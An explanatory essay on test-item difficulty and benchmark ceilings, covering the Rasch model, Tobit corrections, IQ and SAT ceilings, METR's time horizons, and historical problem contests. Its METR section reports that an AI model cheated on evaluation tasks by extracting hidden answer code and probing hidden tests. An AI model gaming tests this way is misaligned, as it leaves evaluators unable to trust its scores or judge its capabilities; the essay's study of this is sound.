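# Can people write test questions harder than they can solve?

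## Test items, difficulty, and what it means to write one beyond your own ability

A test is a set of questions for measuring how much each taker knows or can do. The takers may be schoolchildren, candidates for a profession, or AI models. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, developed its methods for people, and AI researchers now apply many of them to models. A test can rank its takers only if it includes questions that some of them get wrong.

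To measure the best test takers, a test needs questions that even they can fail. The people who write those questions have to know the answers, but they may be no better at the subject than the test takers. Whether someone can write a question "harder than they can solve" depends on what that phrase means, and it has at least four senses.

### The basic terms

An *item* is one question or task in a test. Its *answer key* is the answer or checking procedure that a grader uses to score responses. A *closed-ended question* has one definite answer, so a grader can mark each response right or wrong. An item's *solve rate* is the share of solvers, or of attempts, that get it right. For example, if 30 of 100 students answer an item correctly, its solve rate is 30%.

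AI researchers call a standard collection of items for comparing systems a *benchmark*. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method, in which people write pairs of questions and answers, the answers count as correct by design, and systems are graded by comparing their output with the key. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation is one case of a *ceiling effect*, in which a test can't measure differences among able takers because they score at or near the maximum. A *floor effect* is the same problem at the bottom, when nearly everyone scores zero.

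*Ability* has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The Educational Testing Service's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* defines it as whatever knowledge, skills or other characteristics of a test taker the test measures. A person therefore has one ability on a spelling test and another on a chess test. An item's *difficulty* is its position on the same scale as ability. In *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model*, the psychometrician Benjamin Wright explains this shared scale by comparing it to height. He imagines an examiner who holds sticks of various lengths against a person and notes which ones the person is taller than. The sticks are the items, and their lengths are the difficulties.

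### The Rasch model

The simplest way to put numbers on that scale comes from the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, gave each person one parameter, θ, and each item one parameter, σ, and set the chance of a correct answer at θσ/(1 + θσ). In this form a larger σ means an easier item. Most later writers take logarithms, with θ = exp(ability) and σ = exp(−difficulty), which turns the product into a difference:

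$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}))}$$

A test taker's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the gap between their ability and the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Both are measured in *logits*, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.72.

Suppose an author of ability 1 meets an item of difficulty 2 *cold*, meaning without having written it or seen its answer, and under the same conditions as the test taker. The gap between ability and difficulty is −1, so the odds of success are exp(−1) = 0.37 to 1, and the chance of a correct answer is 0.37/1.37, or about 27%. At a gap of −3, the chance drops to 5%. "Cannot solve" is therefore a matter of degree in this model. A reasonable convention is to call an item beyond an author when its difficulty exceeds the author's ability,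 because the author is then more likely to fail than to succeed.

The 27% no longer applies once the author has written the item and holds the key, because the formula describes ordinary takers. In his advice on checking data, Wright discusses takers who succeed on an item more than three logits above their ability, which has a chance of at most about 1 in 21. He recommends asking whether the taker guessed, cheated or had special preparation for that item. Having written the item is an extreme case of special preparation.

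The formula also has no term for who wrote the item. Difficulty depends on how test takers do, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether an author of ability 1 can write an item of difficulty 2. Any link between an author's ability and an item's difficulty has to come from outside the formula. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a working paper on the economics of AI benchmarks, assumes one. In its formal model, better expert input makes an item more difficult, and the cost of an item rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither implies that an item's difficulty is limited to the expert's own ability.

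Solve rates alone don't measure difficulty, because they depend on who took the test. Under the Rasch model, an item of difficulty 2 has a solve rate of about 12% among takers of ability 0, 50% among takers of ability 2, and 88% among takers of ability 4. *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* states that objective measurement requires the comparison of two items to be the same whoever answers them. Rasch showed that his model meets this condition in principle, because an analyst can estimate item difficulties without knowing people's abilities, using only each person's total number of correct answers.

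This requires a strong assumption, that everyone's ability can be placed on a single line. Wright explains that if one person does better on the easy items and another does better on the hard ones, "more able" no longer has a clear meaning. Specialists often cause this problem. A knot theorist may beat a stronger all-round mathematician on knots and lose to her on everything else, and a single number for each of them hides this difference. The problem matters for people who write hard tests, because much of their ability to write difficult items comes from knowing one area deeply, while their knowledge of other areas is ordinary.

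### Four senses of "harder than the author can solve"

Each sense has a simple example.

- (a) *The author would fail it cold.* A history teacher finds the date of a minor treaty in an archive and puts it in a quiz; the day before, she could not have answered.
- (b) *The author's peers fail it.* A knot theorist asks about a family of knots she has studied for ten years, and her colleagues in other branches of mathematics get it wrong.
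- (c) *No person solves it within the test's limits.* An examiner asks for the product of two 100-digit numbers, in one minute, without paper.
- (d) *Nobody knows the answer.* Someone asks for the ten digits of pi that begin at decimal place 10^100.

If the standard is that the author would fail the item without preparation, people can clearly write such items with little effort. The history teacher needed only a source that her students lack. Authors can also choose the answer first and build the problem around it, which gives a *planted solution*. But an item that meets this standard may add little to the test. In the earlier example, the author has ability 1 and the item has difficulty 2. If the best taker has ability 4, that taker still solves the item 88% of the time. A test aimed at strong takers needs items near *their* ability, regardless of the author's. In Esposito and Zhang's model,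 an item separates the leading AI systems best when its difficulty is close to their capability, and poorly when it is far below or above.

The answer is also yes when the author's peers are the ones who fail, but for a different reason. The knot theorist might solve her own question in an afternoon without preparation, so the item need not be beyond her. But once an organiser collects such items from enough specialists, the whole test is beyond each contributor. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians in spring 2026, in fields from algebraic geometry to probability theory. It is hard to imagine one contributor who could answer them all without preparation. The organisers excluded questions whose solutions depended on results that were not publicly accessible, because an AI model would then fail merely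 for lack of the source. Many contributors disliked this rule and would have preferred to draw on their current research.

Whether a person can write an item that no one solves within a test's limits depends mostly on those limits. The examiner with the two 100-digit numbers gets the key from a computer at once, while the takers have a minute and no paper. Any advantage the author has over the takers in time, tools or reference works will do. Limits also affect how machines score. When Stump and colleagues ran their questions again in September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the 100 with a code interpreter. Without one, it used up its budget on repeated web searches and solved 68. Shortening the time limit until no one can solve an item makes the item harder, but it may then measure speed at arithmetic instead of the ability the examiner wanted to test. It is more demanding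 to write an item that no person solves even with weeks of work and every tool, and still have a correct key.

It is easy to write a question whose answer nobody knows, but nobody can then supply the answer for its key. The question about pi takes a single line and is well-posed and closed-ended, but it is useless as an ordinary test item because no grader could score a response. Stump and colleagues excluded open problems and asked for questions with known answers. Some open problems can still be graded, because a grader can check a proposed answer without having one in advance. For example, a computer can check a claimed factor of a very large number with one division. The answer key for such a problem is a checking procedure, so the author never needs the solution.

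The senses overlap only partly. If nobody knows the answer to an item, then the author, the author's peers and everyone else would fail it without preparation. The treaty question may be one that its author would fail but everyone else who teaches the period would pass, while the knot question is one that its author can answer and the colleagues cannot. Evidence that people can write one kind of item therefore does not by itself show that they can write the others.

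### What an author has to supply

To produce a usable hard test item, a writer must supply a well-posed question, a correct answer key, an estimate of difficulty, and test takers on whom to check that estimate. A writer can fail at any one of these and still succeed at the others.

A question is well-posed if it has enough information, no contradictions, and no ambiguity that would change the answer. A question on a closed-ended test also needs what Stump and colleagues called a "unique, well-defined, unguessable answer", meaning that a reader who makes several guesses without working out the problem should have no realistic chance. Their contributors sometimes found this requirement hard to meet, and several questions turned out to have only a handful of possible answers. A question that is very difficult to solve can still have a high solve rate if people can guess the answer.

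A person who writes a question can still get its answer wrong. In Leipzig, each contributor first entered a question and an answer, and had to write out a full solution only later. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake in the original construction and changed the answer. Review by other people and by AI models led to more changes. Late in the process, the authors corrected four more answers, three of them to match what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

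An author uses the estimate of difficulty to judge whether an item will be near the takers' ability. Marro and colleagues see a fundamental obstacle to this for human authors at the frontier. They argue that a problem may look hard because it needs a new insight, but also because its wording leaves something out, because the person judging it lacks some background, or because it has no solution. Telling these apart requires solving the problem or coming close, which people can't be relied on to do. The argument is strong against judging difficulty by inspection. It is weaker when the author built the problem and knows how the solution runs, and it doesn't rule out measuring difficulty by giving the item to takers and counting how many solve it.

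In Leipzig the takers were five AI models. The organisers used a *model-failure filter*, a rule that accepts an item only if some or all of a set of AI models answer it wrongly; in this case at most three of the five could be right. A filter of this kind gives a rough check on difficulty. A position on the Rasch scale takes many more responses. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) used difficulties that rested on a median of 2,155 student responses per item, with a median standard error of 0.054 logits. Wright gives a formula for this error. When all takers have the same ability, it reduces to

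$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{s(N-s)}}$$

where N is the number of takers and s the number who answer correctly. With 2,155 takers, half of them right, the error is 0.04 logits. With ten takers, one of them right, it is 1.05, which is wider than the whole gap between author and item in the 27% example.

Hard tests usually resemble the second case. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) used AI models as the test takers and fitted the Rasch model to their answers. But there are far fewer distinct models than students, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration on tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than on large human samples. Qualified people are also scarce. *QuantumBench* (2025), a benchmark of quantum physics problems, could not enlist experts in every subfield, so it used physicists'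 ratings of difficulty instead of measuring human accuracy.

If no taker solves the item, s is zero and the formula gives no finite estimate of difficulty. Wright's procedure for estimating difficulty by hand therefore begins by deleting every item that no one gets right. The item's writer learns only that it was too hard for these takers, and an item with a wrong key or no solution could have produced the same scores.

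## What happens to scores when a test is too easy

An examiner learns little about who is most able from a question that nearly everyone answers correctly, and can use the Rasch model to calculate how much the question reveals.

### How much an easy item contributes

Psychometricians measure an item's contribution with its *information function*. Under the Rasch model, this function is P(1 − P), where P is the taker's chance of answering correctly. It peaks at 0.25 when P is 50%, and falls to 0.048 when P is 95% and 0.0099 when P is 99%.

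The same expression plays two parts in the model. It is the slope of the Rasch curve, so it gives the number of points by which the expected score on the item rises for each extra logit of ability. It is also the variance of a single right-or-wrong response, so it gives the amount of luck in the score. Over a whole test, the expected score rises by I points per logit, where I is the sum of P(1 − P) over the items, and luck scatters the score with a standard deviation of √I. To turn that scatter into an error in ability, divide it by the slope:

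$$I=\sum_i P_i(1-P_i), \qquad \text{SE}=\frac{\sqrt{I}}{I}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{I}}$$

Take a test of 100 items, all of difficulty 0.

| Ability | Chance on each item | Expected score out of 100 | Total information | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25.0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 73 | 19.7 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 88 | 10.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 95 | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98% | 98 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
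| 5 | 99% | 99 | 0.66 | 1.23 |

A test taker of ability 3 answers an item of difficulty 4 correctly 27% of the time, while one of ability 5 does so 73% of the time. But on this easy test their expected scores are only four points apart, at 95 and 99, and luck alone moves the weaker taker's score by about two points in either direction.

The standard error of 1.23 is too low because the formula is an approximation that works badly near the maximum score. About half of test takers with ability 5 answer every item correctly. The model gives no finite estimate of ability for a perfect score, since a higher ability always makes that score slightly more likely.

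Adding easy items improves precision very little. To measure a test-taker of ability 5 with a standard error of 0.20, an examiner would need about 3,760 items of difficulty 0. A hundred items of difficulty 5 would be enough, so each of these gives about as much information as 38 of the easy ones. An item five logits too hard gives as little information as one five logits too easy.

### Ceiling effects in studies of people

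A ceiling also distorts measurements of change. Suppose a student gains one logit a year, starting from 0, and takes the 100-item test every year. Her expected scores are 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99. Her yearly gain in score shrinks from 23 points to 1, although her ability grows at a constant rate. Researchers who follow people over time have found this false curvature in their data, along with regression slopes that are too small. A chart of benchmark scores also flattens as AI models approach 100%, whether or not their progress has slowed.

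Many published memory tests have low ceilings. The psychologist Bob Uttl reported in 2005 that ceiling effects occurred in at least 25% of list-learning tasks with 9 to 15 items and at least 50% of paired-associates tasks, in which people learn pairs of words and later recall one from the other. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) cites these figures.

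Uttl also gave 208 undergraduates memory tests of various lengths, and they remembered much more than the published norms had suggested. A clinician who uses one of the short tests can't tell an excellent memory from an average one, and so could miss a patient's decline from excellent to average. A longer list fixes this, and a psychologist can write one without being able to memorise it.

A ceiling does less harm when researchers average over many takers. Some American school districts judge teachers by "value added", which is roughly how much their pupils' test scores exceed what earlier scores predict. A teacher whose pupils already score near the maximum might seem to add little. Koedel and Betts (2010) found in *Value Added to What?* that ceilings had a negligible effect on these estimates over a wide range of severity. The effect became serious only when the ceiling approached that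 of a minimum-competency test, which most pupils are expected to pass.

That result is reassuring for schools, probably because most classes have many pupils who score well below the maximum, and the test can still measure their gains. It is less reassuring for a benchmark, where the few takers at the top are usually of most interest.

### What a statistical correction can recover

When data have a ceiling, statisticians often use the *Tobit model*, named after the economist James Tobin. *Robustness of statistical methods* describes its main assumption, which is that each taker has an underlying score z, drawn from a normal distribution, and the test records z if it is below the ceiling and the ceiling value otherwise. This is called *censoring*, and it keeps high scorers in the data as people whose underlying score is at least the maximum, whereas *truncation* removes them altogether.

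To fit the model, the analyst looks for the mean μ and standard deviation σ that make the recorded scores most likely. A taker below the ceiling contributes the probability density at their score. A taker at the ceiling c contributes the probability of lying anywhere above it:

$$P(z \ge c)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A rough version of the calculation uses only the median and the share of students with the maximum score. Suppose 100 students take a test marked out of 100, the median score is 92, and 30 students score the maximum. In a normal distribution, 30% of values lie more than 0.52 standard deviations above the mean. The 8 points between 92 and 100 therefore equal 0.52 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 15. The estimated mean of the underlying scores is 92, while a plain average of the recorded scores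 would be about 89.

The model can recover the mean and spread of a group, but it can't rank the 30 students at the top. It gives each of them the same expected underlying score, about 110, because they all got the same score on the test. If the analyst also has their results from another test, the model can use those results to predict who is stronger, but then the ranking comes from the other test.

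The choice of model can also change an estimated relationship a great deal. *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes* analysed 4,059 ratings of mood after class on a scale from 1 to 7, of which 28.8% were at the maximum. One extra point of mood before class was associated with 0.28 extra points afterwards in the ordinary multilevel model and 0.63 in the Tobit model. The ceiling may not explain the whole difference, because a multilevel model normally allows for lasting differences between dancers, while the Tobit version took account of repeated ratings only in its standard errors.

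All of this depends on the assumed shape of the distribution above the ceiling, where there are no data to check it. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* used simulations and a joint-replacement register to compare methods. Multilevel Tobit models recovered the effects of interest under specific assumptions, while single-level ones failed to remove the distortion in one analysis of change. The choice of method matters in practice because, according to the paper, a poor analysis could lead health services to restrict operations for obese patients. Since "design trumps analysis in most scenarios", the paper recommends using an instrument without a ceiling where possible.

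The assumption that abilities follow a bell curve is even harder to defend for AI models. A leaderboard may have a few dozen entries, several of them successive versions from one company.

### Borrowing items from an older group

Schools have long had a better remedy for able children, called *above-level testing*, in which they take a test written for older children. The best-known example is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It gave the SAT, an American college admission test for students of about 17, to 12- and 13-year-olds who had scored in the top few percent on tests for their own age.

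On the SAT, these children's scores spread out again. The math section is scored from 200 to 800. A score of 390 before age 13 was enough to enter the study's first group, roughly the top 1% of the age group. A later group required 700, which about 1 child in 10,000 reached. On a test for their own age, children from both groups would have scored near the maximum.

The Rasch model shows why a harder test separates able children better. Suppose two children have abilities of 3 and 5. On the 100 items of difficulty 0, they score about 95 and 99. On 100 items of difficulty 4, they score about 27 and 73, and the standard error of each ability estimate falls to 0.23. The study's follow-ups suggest that the wider spread of SAT scores reflected real differences, since even within the top 1%, the children with higher scores earned more doctorates and patents as adults.

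But above-level testing relies on a test already made for a more advanced group. The SAT's developers wrote its items for 17-year-olds and could try them out on large numbers of 17-year-olds, so they knew how hard each item was before any 12-year-old saw it. No group is more advanced than the best human experts, so someone who wants to measure those experts has no harder test to borrow from and no stronger group on which to calibrate new items.

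For AI models, people have so far served as the older group. Developers could start with a school exam that models failed, then move on to university exams and later to research questions as models improved. Each step used items that people had already shown they could solve. The supply of such items runs out, subject by subject, as models reach the level of the best people. The nearest substitute is to give the same people more time, so that a task can take days instead of minutes.

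### IQ scores that almost no one reaches

IQ testing reached the same limit long before AI research did. IQ scores conventionally have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they follow a normal distribution, about 1 person in 740 scores at least 145, 1 in 32,000 at least 160, and 1 in 3.5 million at least 175.

Publishers set a test's norms by giving it to a sample of the population. For the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, which covers ages 6 to 16, the sample was 2,200 children, or 200 for each year of age. In a random sample of 200, the expected number of children scoring above 145 is 0.27. The score that marks a child as 1 in 32,000 therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

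Subtests with low ceilings can also reverse the order of two children. Suppose three subtests each have a maximum score of 20. One child scores 20 on arithmetic and 9 on each of the other two, for a total of 38. Another scores 14 on each of the three, for a total of 42. If the arithmetic subtest had included harder items, the first child could have earned 32 on it and finished ahead, with a total of 50.

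In 2008 Pearson, the publisher, issued *extended norms* for the fourth edition of the children's test, which raised the highest possible score from 160 to 210. Under the ordinary tables, two children may both receive the top scaled score on a subtest even though one answered several more items correctly. Extended norms can separate those two children, but they add no new hard items and can't separate two children who both answered every item correctly.

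A few enthusiasts have written the hard items themselves. The best-known result is probably Ronald Hoeflin's Mega Test, an untimed test of 48 items that *Omni* magazine printed in 1985. Hoeflin meant it to identify people at the one-in-a-million level. About 4,000 readers sent in answers. A random sample of that size would contain, on average, 0.004 people at that level. Readers who volunteer for a very hard puzzle are surely more able than average, but nobody knows by how much. Hoeflin set his norms partly from the scores test-takers reported from other tests, most of which had lower ceilings than his.

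Calibrating an item's difficulty with a standard error of 0.20 logits takes about 100 people who each have an even chance of solving it. For an item at the level of IQ 160, a researcher would have to screen about 3.2 million people to find 100 who score that high, and for an item at IQ 175, about 350 million. In principle, the researcher could instead use a larger number of less able test takers, but the estimate would then depend on their few correct answers, some of which would come from lucky guesses or from people who happened to know that kind of puzzle.

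Hoeflin could write items that almost everyone failed, and he knew the answers, but he had too few able test takers to find out how hard the items were.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the clearest example of a ceiling in current AI testing. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to human time, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is the model's *50% time horizon*. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human experts, and the model may finish them much faster.

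The method needs both tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails. By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that models failed. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

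Five tasks give only an imprecise estimate of a model's ability. Even if all five were exactly at the model's level, they would supply 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 units of information on the Rasch scale, for a standard error of 0.89 logits. Shorter tasks add some information, but less the further they fall below the model's ability. METR runs each task six times, but repeats can't replace new tasks because a model often gets the same result each time. For example, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

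METR's estimates were already very uncertain below the 16-hour mark. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced an even wider range because it cheated. In its June summary of the evaluation, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same setup.

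METR then had to decide whether to score the cheated runs as failures, score them as successes, or leave them out. Depending on that choice, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, and METR regards none of the values as a reliable measure of what the model can do. The choice would matter little on a test with plenty of tasks near the model's level.

Other decisions by the analysts also affect estimates more near the ceiling. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its *regularisation*, a method that pulls extreme estimates towards moderate values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. In a post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave this as one example of results becoming more sensitive to analysis as the suite saturates. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026)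 moved to a larger suite in January, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while those of some older models fell.

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere rose almost steadily with each doubling. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch is visible because the suite has many short tasks. Above 16 hours there are too few tasks to show whether the curve bends again, so a figure such as 270 hours depends on extending it with almost no data.

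An evaluator could switch to another subject to find tasks that models fail. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of time horizons, reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. But adding such tasks to a programming test would make it measure both programming and image perception, so it wouldn't show how much better the newest models had become at programming.

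METR's own solution was to write longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the result on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. The human times for these are understandably estimates, since paying several experts to spend weeks on one task is expensive, but this means the hardest items again have the least reliable calibration.

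The update also has tasks that call for judgement, and the models were far from the ceiling on these. In one task they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks leave room to measure improvement, but they rely on human graders instead of an automatic check.

OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. At 46%, each task supplies almost the maximum possible information (0.248), so the shorter tasks measured the agents better in October than in March. These are OpenAI's estimates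 of its own work and don't compare directly with METR's, but they suggest that the 16-hour ceiling is specific to tasks that are self-contained, well specified and easy to score. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier work.

### Why a saturated safety test can't rule a capability out

Saturation is a nuisance for most benchmarks but a more serious problem for safety tests. Developers test whether a model could, for example, break into computer networks or automate AI research, and they hope to show that it can't. A score near the maximum can't support that conclusion, whereas a low score can, provided that the evaluators gave the model suitable tools and enough time, and that the model tried.

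On the 100-item test, where every item has difficulty 0, a model of ability 3.5 has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If a model gets a perfect score, an evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that its ability is at least 3.5. The score sets no upper limit, because an ability of 5, 8 or 20 would explain it at least as well. If experts judge a model dangerous from ability 6 upwards, a perfect score is consistent with abilities well below and far above that level, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model has the dangerous capability.

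Cheating can remove the lower limit as well. When a model passes a task by reading the hidden answer, the pass is no evidence that it could have done the task. The pass may be evidence of another worrying ability, but the test's scale doesn't measure that ability.

An evaluator who can't rely on a test score needs other evidence to judge a model. METR considered GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon unusable, but still concluded that the model was not far above the best existing models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. For that evaluation, OpenAI had also given METR answers to a questionnaire about risks and access to the model's raw chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working through a problem.

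In September 2026, METR took a different approach to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to its summary (METR, 2026), which also appears in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a release, METR tested the model's capabilities on five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A contest of this kind has no maximum score, since a faster run is possible until someone reaches the limits of the hardware and the method. METR used the evidence to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in the company's policies.

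## Why authors can write questions they could not solve, and where the advantage ends

A test with a ceiling needs harder questions, and people usually have to write them. An author may know something the test taker doesn't, have more time and better tools, benefit from hindsight, choose among many drafts, or work with other authors, but each of these advantages can run out.

### Knowledge the taker lacks

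Two equally well-informed people know different things, so either can write a quiz that the other fails. *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes* (Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz, 1977) describes an experiment based on this. The researchers recruited 18 male and 18 female pairs at Stanford and arbitrarily made one member of each pair the questioner and the other the contestant. The questioner wrote ten challenging general-knowledge questions, put them to the contestant, and said whether each answer was right. In a control condition, the questions came from another pair.

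*The Correspondence Bias* (Russell, 1992), a master's thesis that reviews the experiment and its successors, reports that the contestants answered an average of four questions out of ten correctly. Because the roles were arbitrary, there is no reason to think the questioners knew more than the contestants. A solve rate of 40% puts the typical question ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 logits above the contestants' ability, and so about 0.41 logits above its author's ability too. The margin is small, but the questioners had little time to prepare and had to rely on what they already knew. They could have answered their own questions without preparation, so the experiment shows only that people can write questions their peers fail, which is easier than writing questions they would fail themselves.

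The contestants rated their own general knowledge well below average and the questioner's well above it, while the questioners, who knew how they had picked the questions, rated both as average. Russell describes several criticisms of these ratings, such as that participants may have felt obliged to treat the quiz as evidence, but none of them affects the quiz scores. When later researchers asked for ratings in areas the quiz hadn't covered, questioners and contestants received almost equal ratings. Likewise, a hard test is poor evidence that its authors know more than the people who take it.

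A private method is more useful to a question writer than a private fact, because it can be used to write any number of questions. The historian Katscher recounts that early in the sixteenth century, the Bologna lecturer Scipione dal Ferro found a way to solve cubic equations of the form x³ + px = q and kept it unpublished. His pupil Antonio Maria Fior challenged the Venetian teacher Niccolò Tartaglia to a contest in 1535. Each man deposited thirty problems with a notary for the other to solve within forty or fifty days. According to History News Network, the stakes were reputation and a dinner for every unsolved problem.

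MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan* reproduces some of Fior's problems along with Tartaglia's account of the contest. In one problem, a tree 12 braccia high breaks so that the height left standing, x, is the cube root of the length broken off, which gives x³ + x = 12. In another, a man sells a sapphire for 500 ducats and his profit, x, is the cube root of what he paid, which gives x³ + x = 500. All thirty problems led to equations of this type. Fior expected Tartaglia to fail them all because, according to the leading textbook of the time, no general rule could solve such equations.

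But there was a rule. To solve x³ + px = q, find two numbers u and v such that

$$u-v=q,\qquad uv=\left(\frac{p}{3}\right)^3,\qquad\text{and then}\qquad x=\sqrt[3]{u}-\sqrt[3]{v}.$$

For the tree, u is about 12.0031 and v about 0.0031. Their cube roots are about 2.290 and 0.146, so the tree broke at a height of about 2.14 braccia. Anyone can check this by cubing 2.14 and adding 2.14, which gives about 12.

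Tartaglia found the rule on 12 February 1535 and solved all thirty problems within two hours. Fior solved none of Tartaglia's, according to Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *MathDuels*, a study of AI models that set problems for one another. Katscher places the discovery eight days before the solutions were due. Tartaglia placed it eight days before the notary was to collect the sealed problems, and the dates fit his version better, since Fior's list is dated 22 February and the solving period came afterwards. If so, Tartaglia had the rule before he saw any of the problems, which makes the two hours easier to believe, though most of the story still comes from his own testimony.

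Fior's thirty problems all tested one thing, whether Tartaglia knew the rule. Tartaglia might have scored close to zero on 11 February and could have solved all thirty on 13 February. The Rasch model assumes that, for a taker of given ability, success on one item is independent of success on another, and a set like Fior's violates this assumption completely. Tartaglia made each of his own thirty problems a different kind, so no one discovery could have given Fior all of them. When the physician Girolamo Cardano later asked to see Fior's problems with their solutions, Tartaglia refused, because Cardano would understand the rule from one solved case.

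Some people in these disputes may have posed questions without having the answers. When Cardano sent Tartaglia several questions, Tartaglia replied that Cardano had got them from another mathematician, couldn't solve them, and wanted the answers from him. Cardano then sent two more questions and gave the messenger their solutions separately, so that Tartaglia would not think he had sent them "rather to get than to give".

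### Time, tools and hindsight

An author can spend a month on a question that the test taker must answer in an hour or two. Suppose an author has a 1% chance of finding the solution in each hour of work. The author would solve the problem about 1.5% of the time in 90 minutes, but 80% of the time in 160 hours, which is roughly a month of full-time work. This author could usually write the answer key for a question they would almost always fail under test conditions.

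This advantage shrinks when the taker gets a similar amount of time or can make many attempts at once, as an AI model can. A hundred independent attempts with a 1.5% chance each would have a 78% chance of including at least one success. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model often gets the same result every time in METR's repeated runs, and the taker still has to recognise which attempt succeeded.

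Hindsight helps because a hard problem can have a short solution. The author who already has the solution knows which of many possible approaches works, and the taker has to find it. A famous example is Problem 6 of the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students:

*Let a and b be positive integers such that ab + 1 divides a² + b². Prove that (a² + b²)/(ab + 1) is the square of an integer.*

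If a = 30 and b = 8, then a² + b² = 964 and ab + 1 = 241, so the quotient is 4, which is a square. To see why, we can keep b = 8 and the quotient 4 fixed and solve for a, which gives a² − 32a + 60 = 0. The two roots add up to 32, so if one is 30, the other is 2. The pair (8, 2) therefore has the same quotient as (30, 8). Repeating the step on (8, 2) gives (2, 0), whose quotient is 2²/1 = 4, the square of the remaining nonzero number.

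The same thing happens with any starting pair. Wu (2024) shows that each step replaces the larger number with a smaller non-negative integer and keeps the quotient the same. The numbers can't shrink forever, so one of them eventually reaches zero, and the quotient is then the square of the other. The technique is called *Vieta jumping*, after Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of an equation to its coefficients.

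Reversing the steps gives the sequence 0, 2, 8, 30, 112, in which each number is four times the previous one minus the one before that. Someone who came across this sequence and noticed the constant quotient could have found the problem and most of its proof together. An author can also plant a solution deliberately. A contestant sees only the finished statement, which mentions neither quadratic equations nor sequences.

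The problem is famous partly because of a story about the people who selected it. *The Legendary Question Six IMO 1988* (albertuskelvin, 2020) quotes the mathematician Arthur Engel, who wrote that none of the six members of the Australian problem committee could solve it. The committee sent it to four of the country's leading number theorists, who also failed after working on it for six hours. The committee then submitted it to the IMO's jury with a double asterisk, which marked it as possibly too hard to use. The jury chose it anyway, and eleven students gave perfect solutions.

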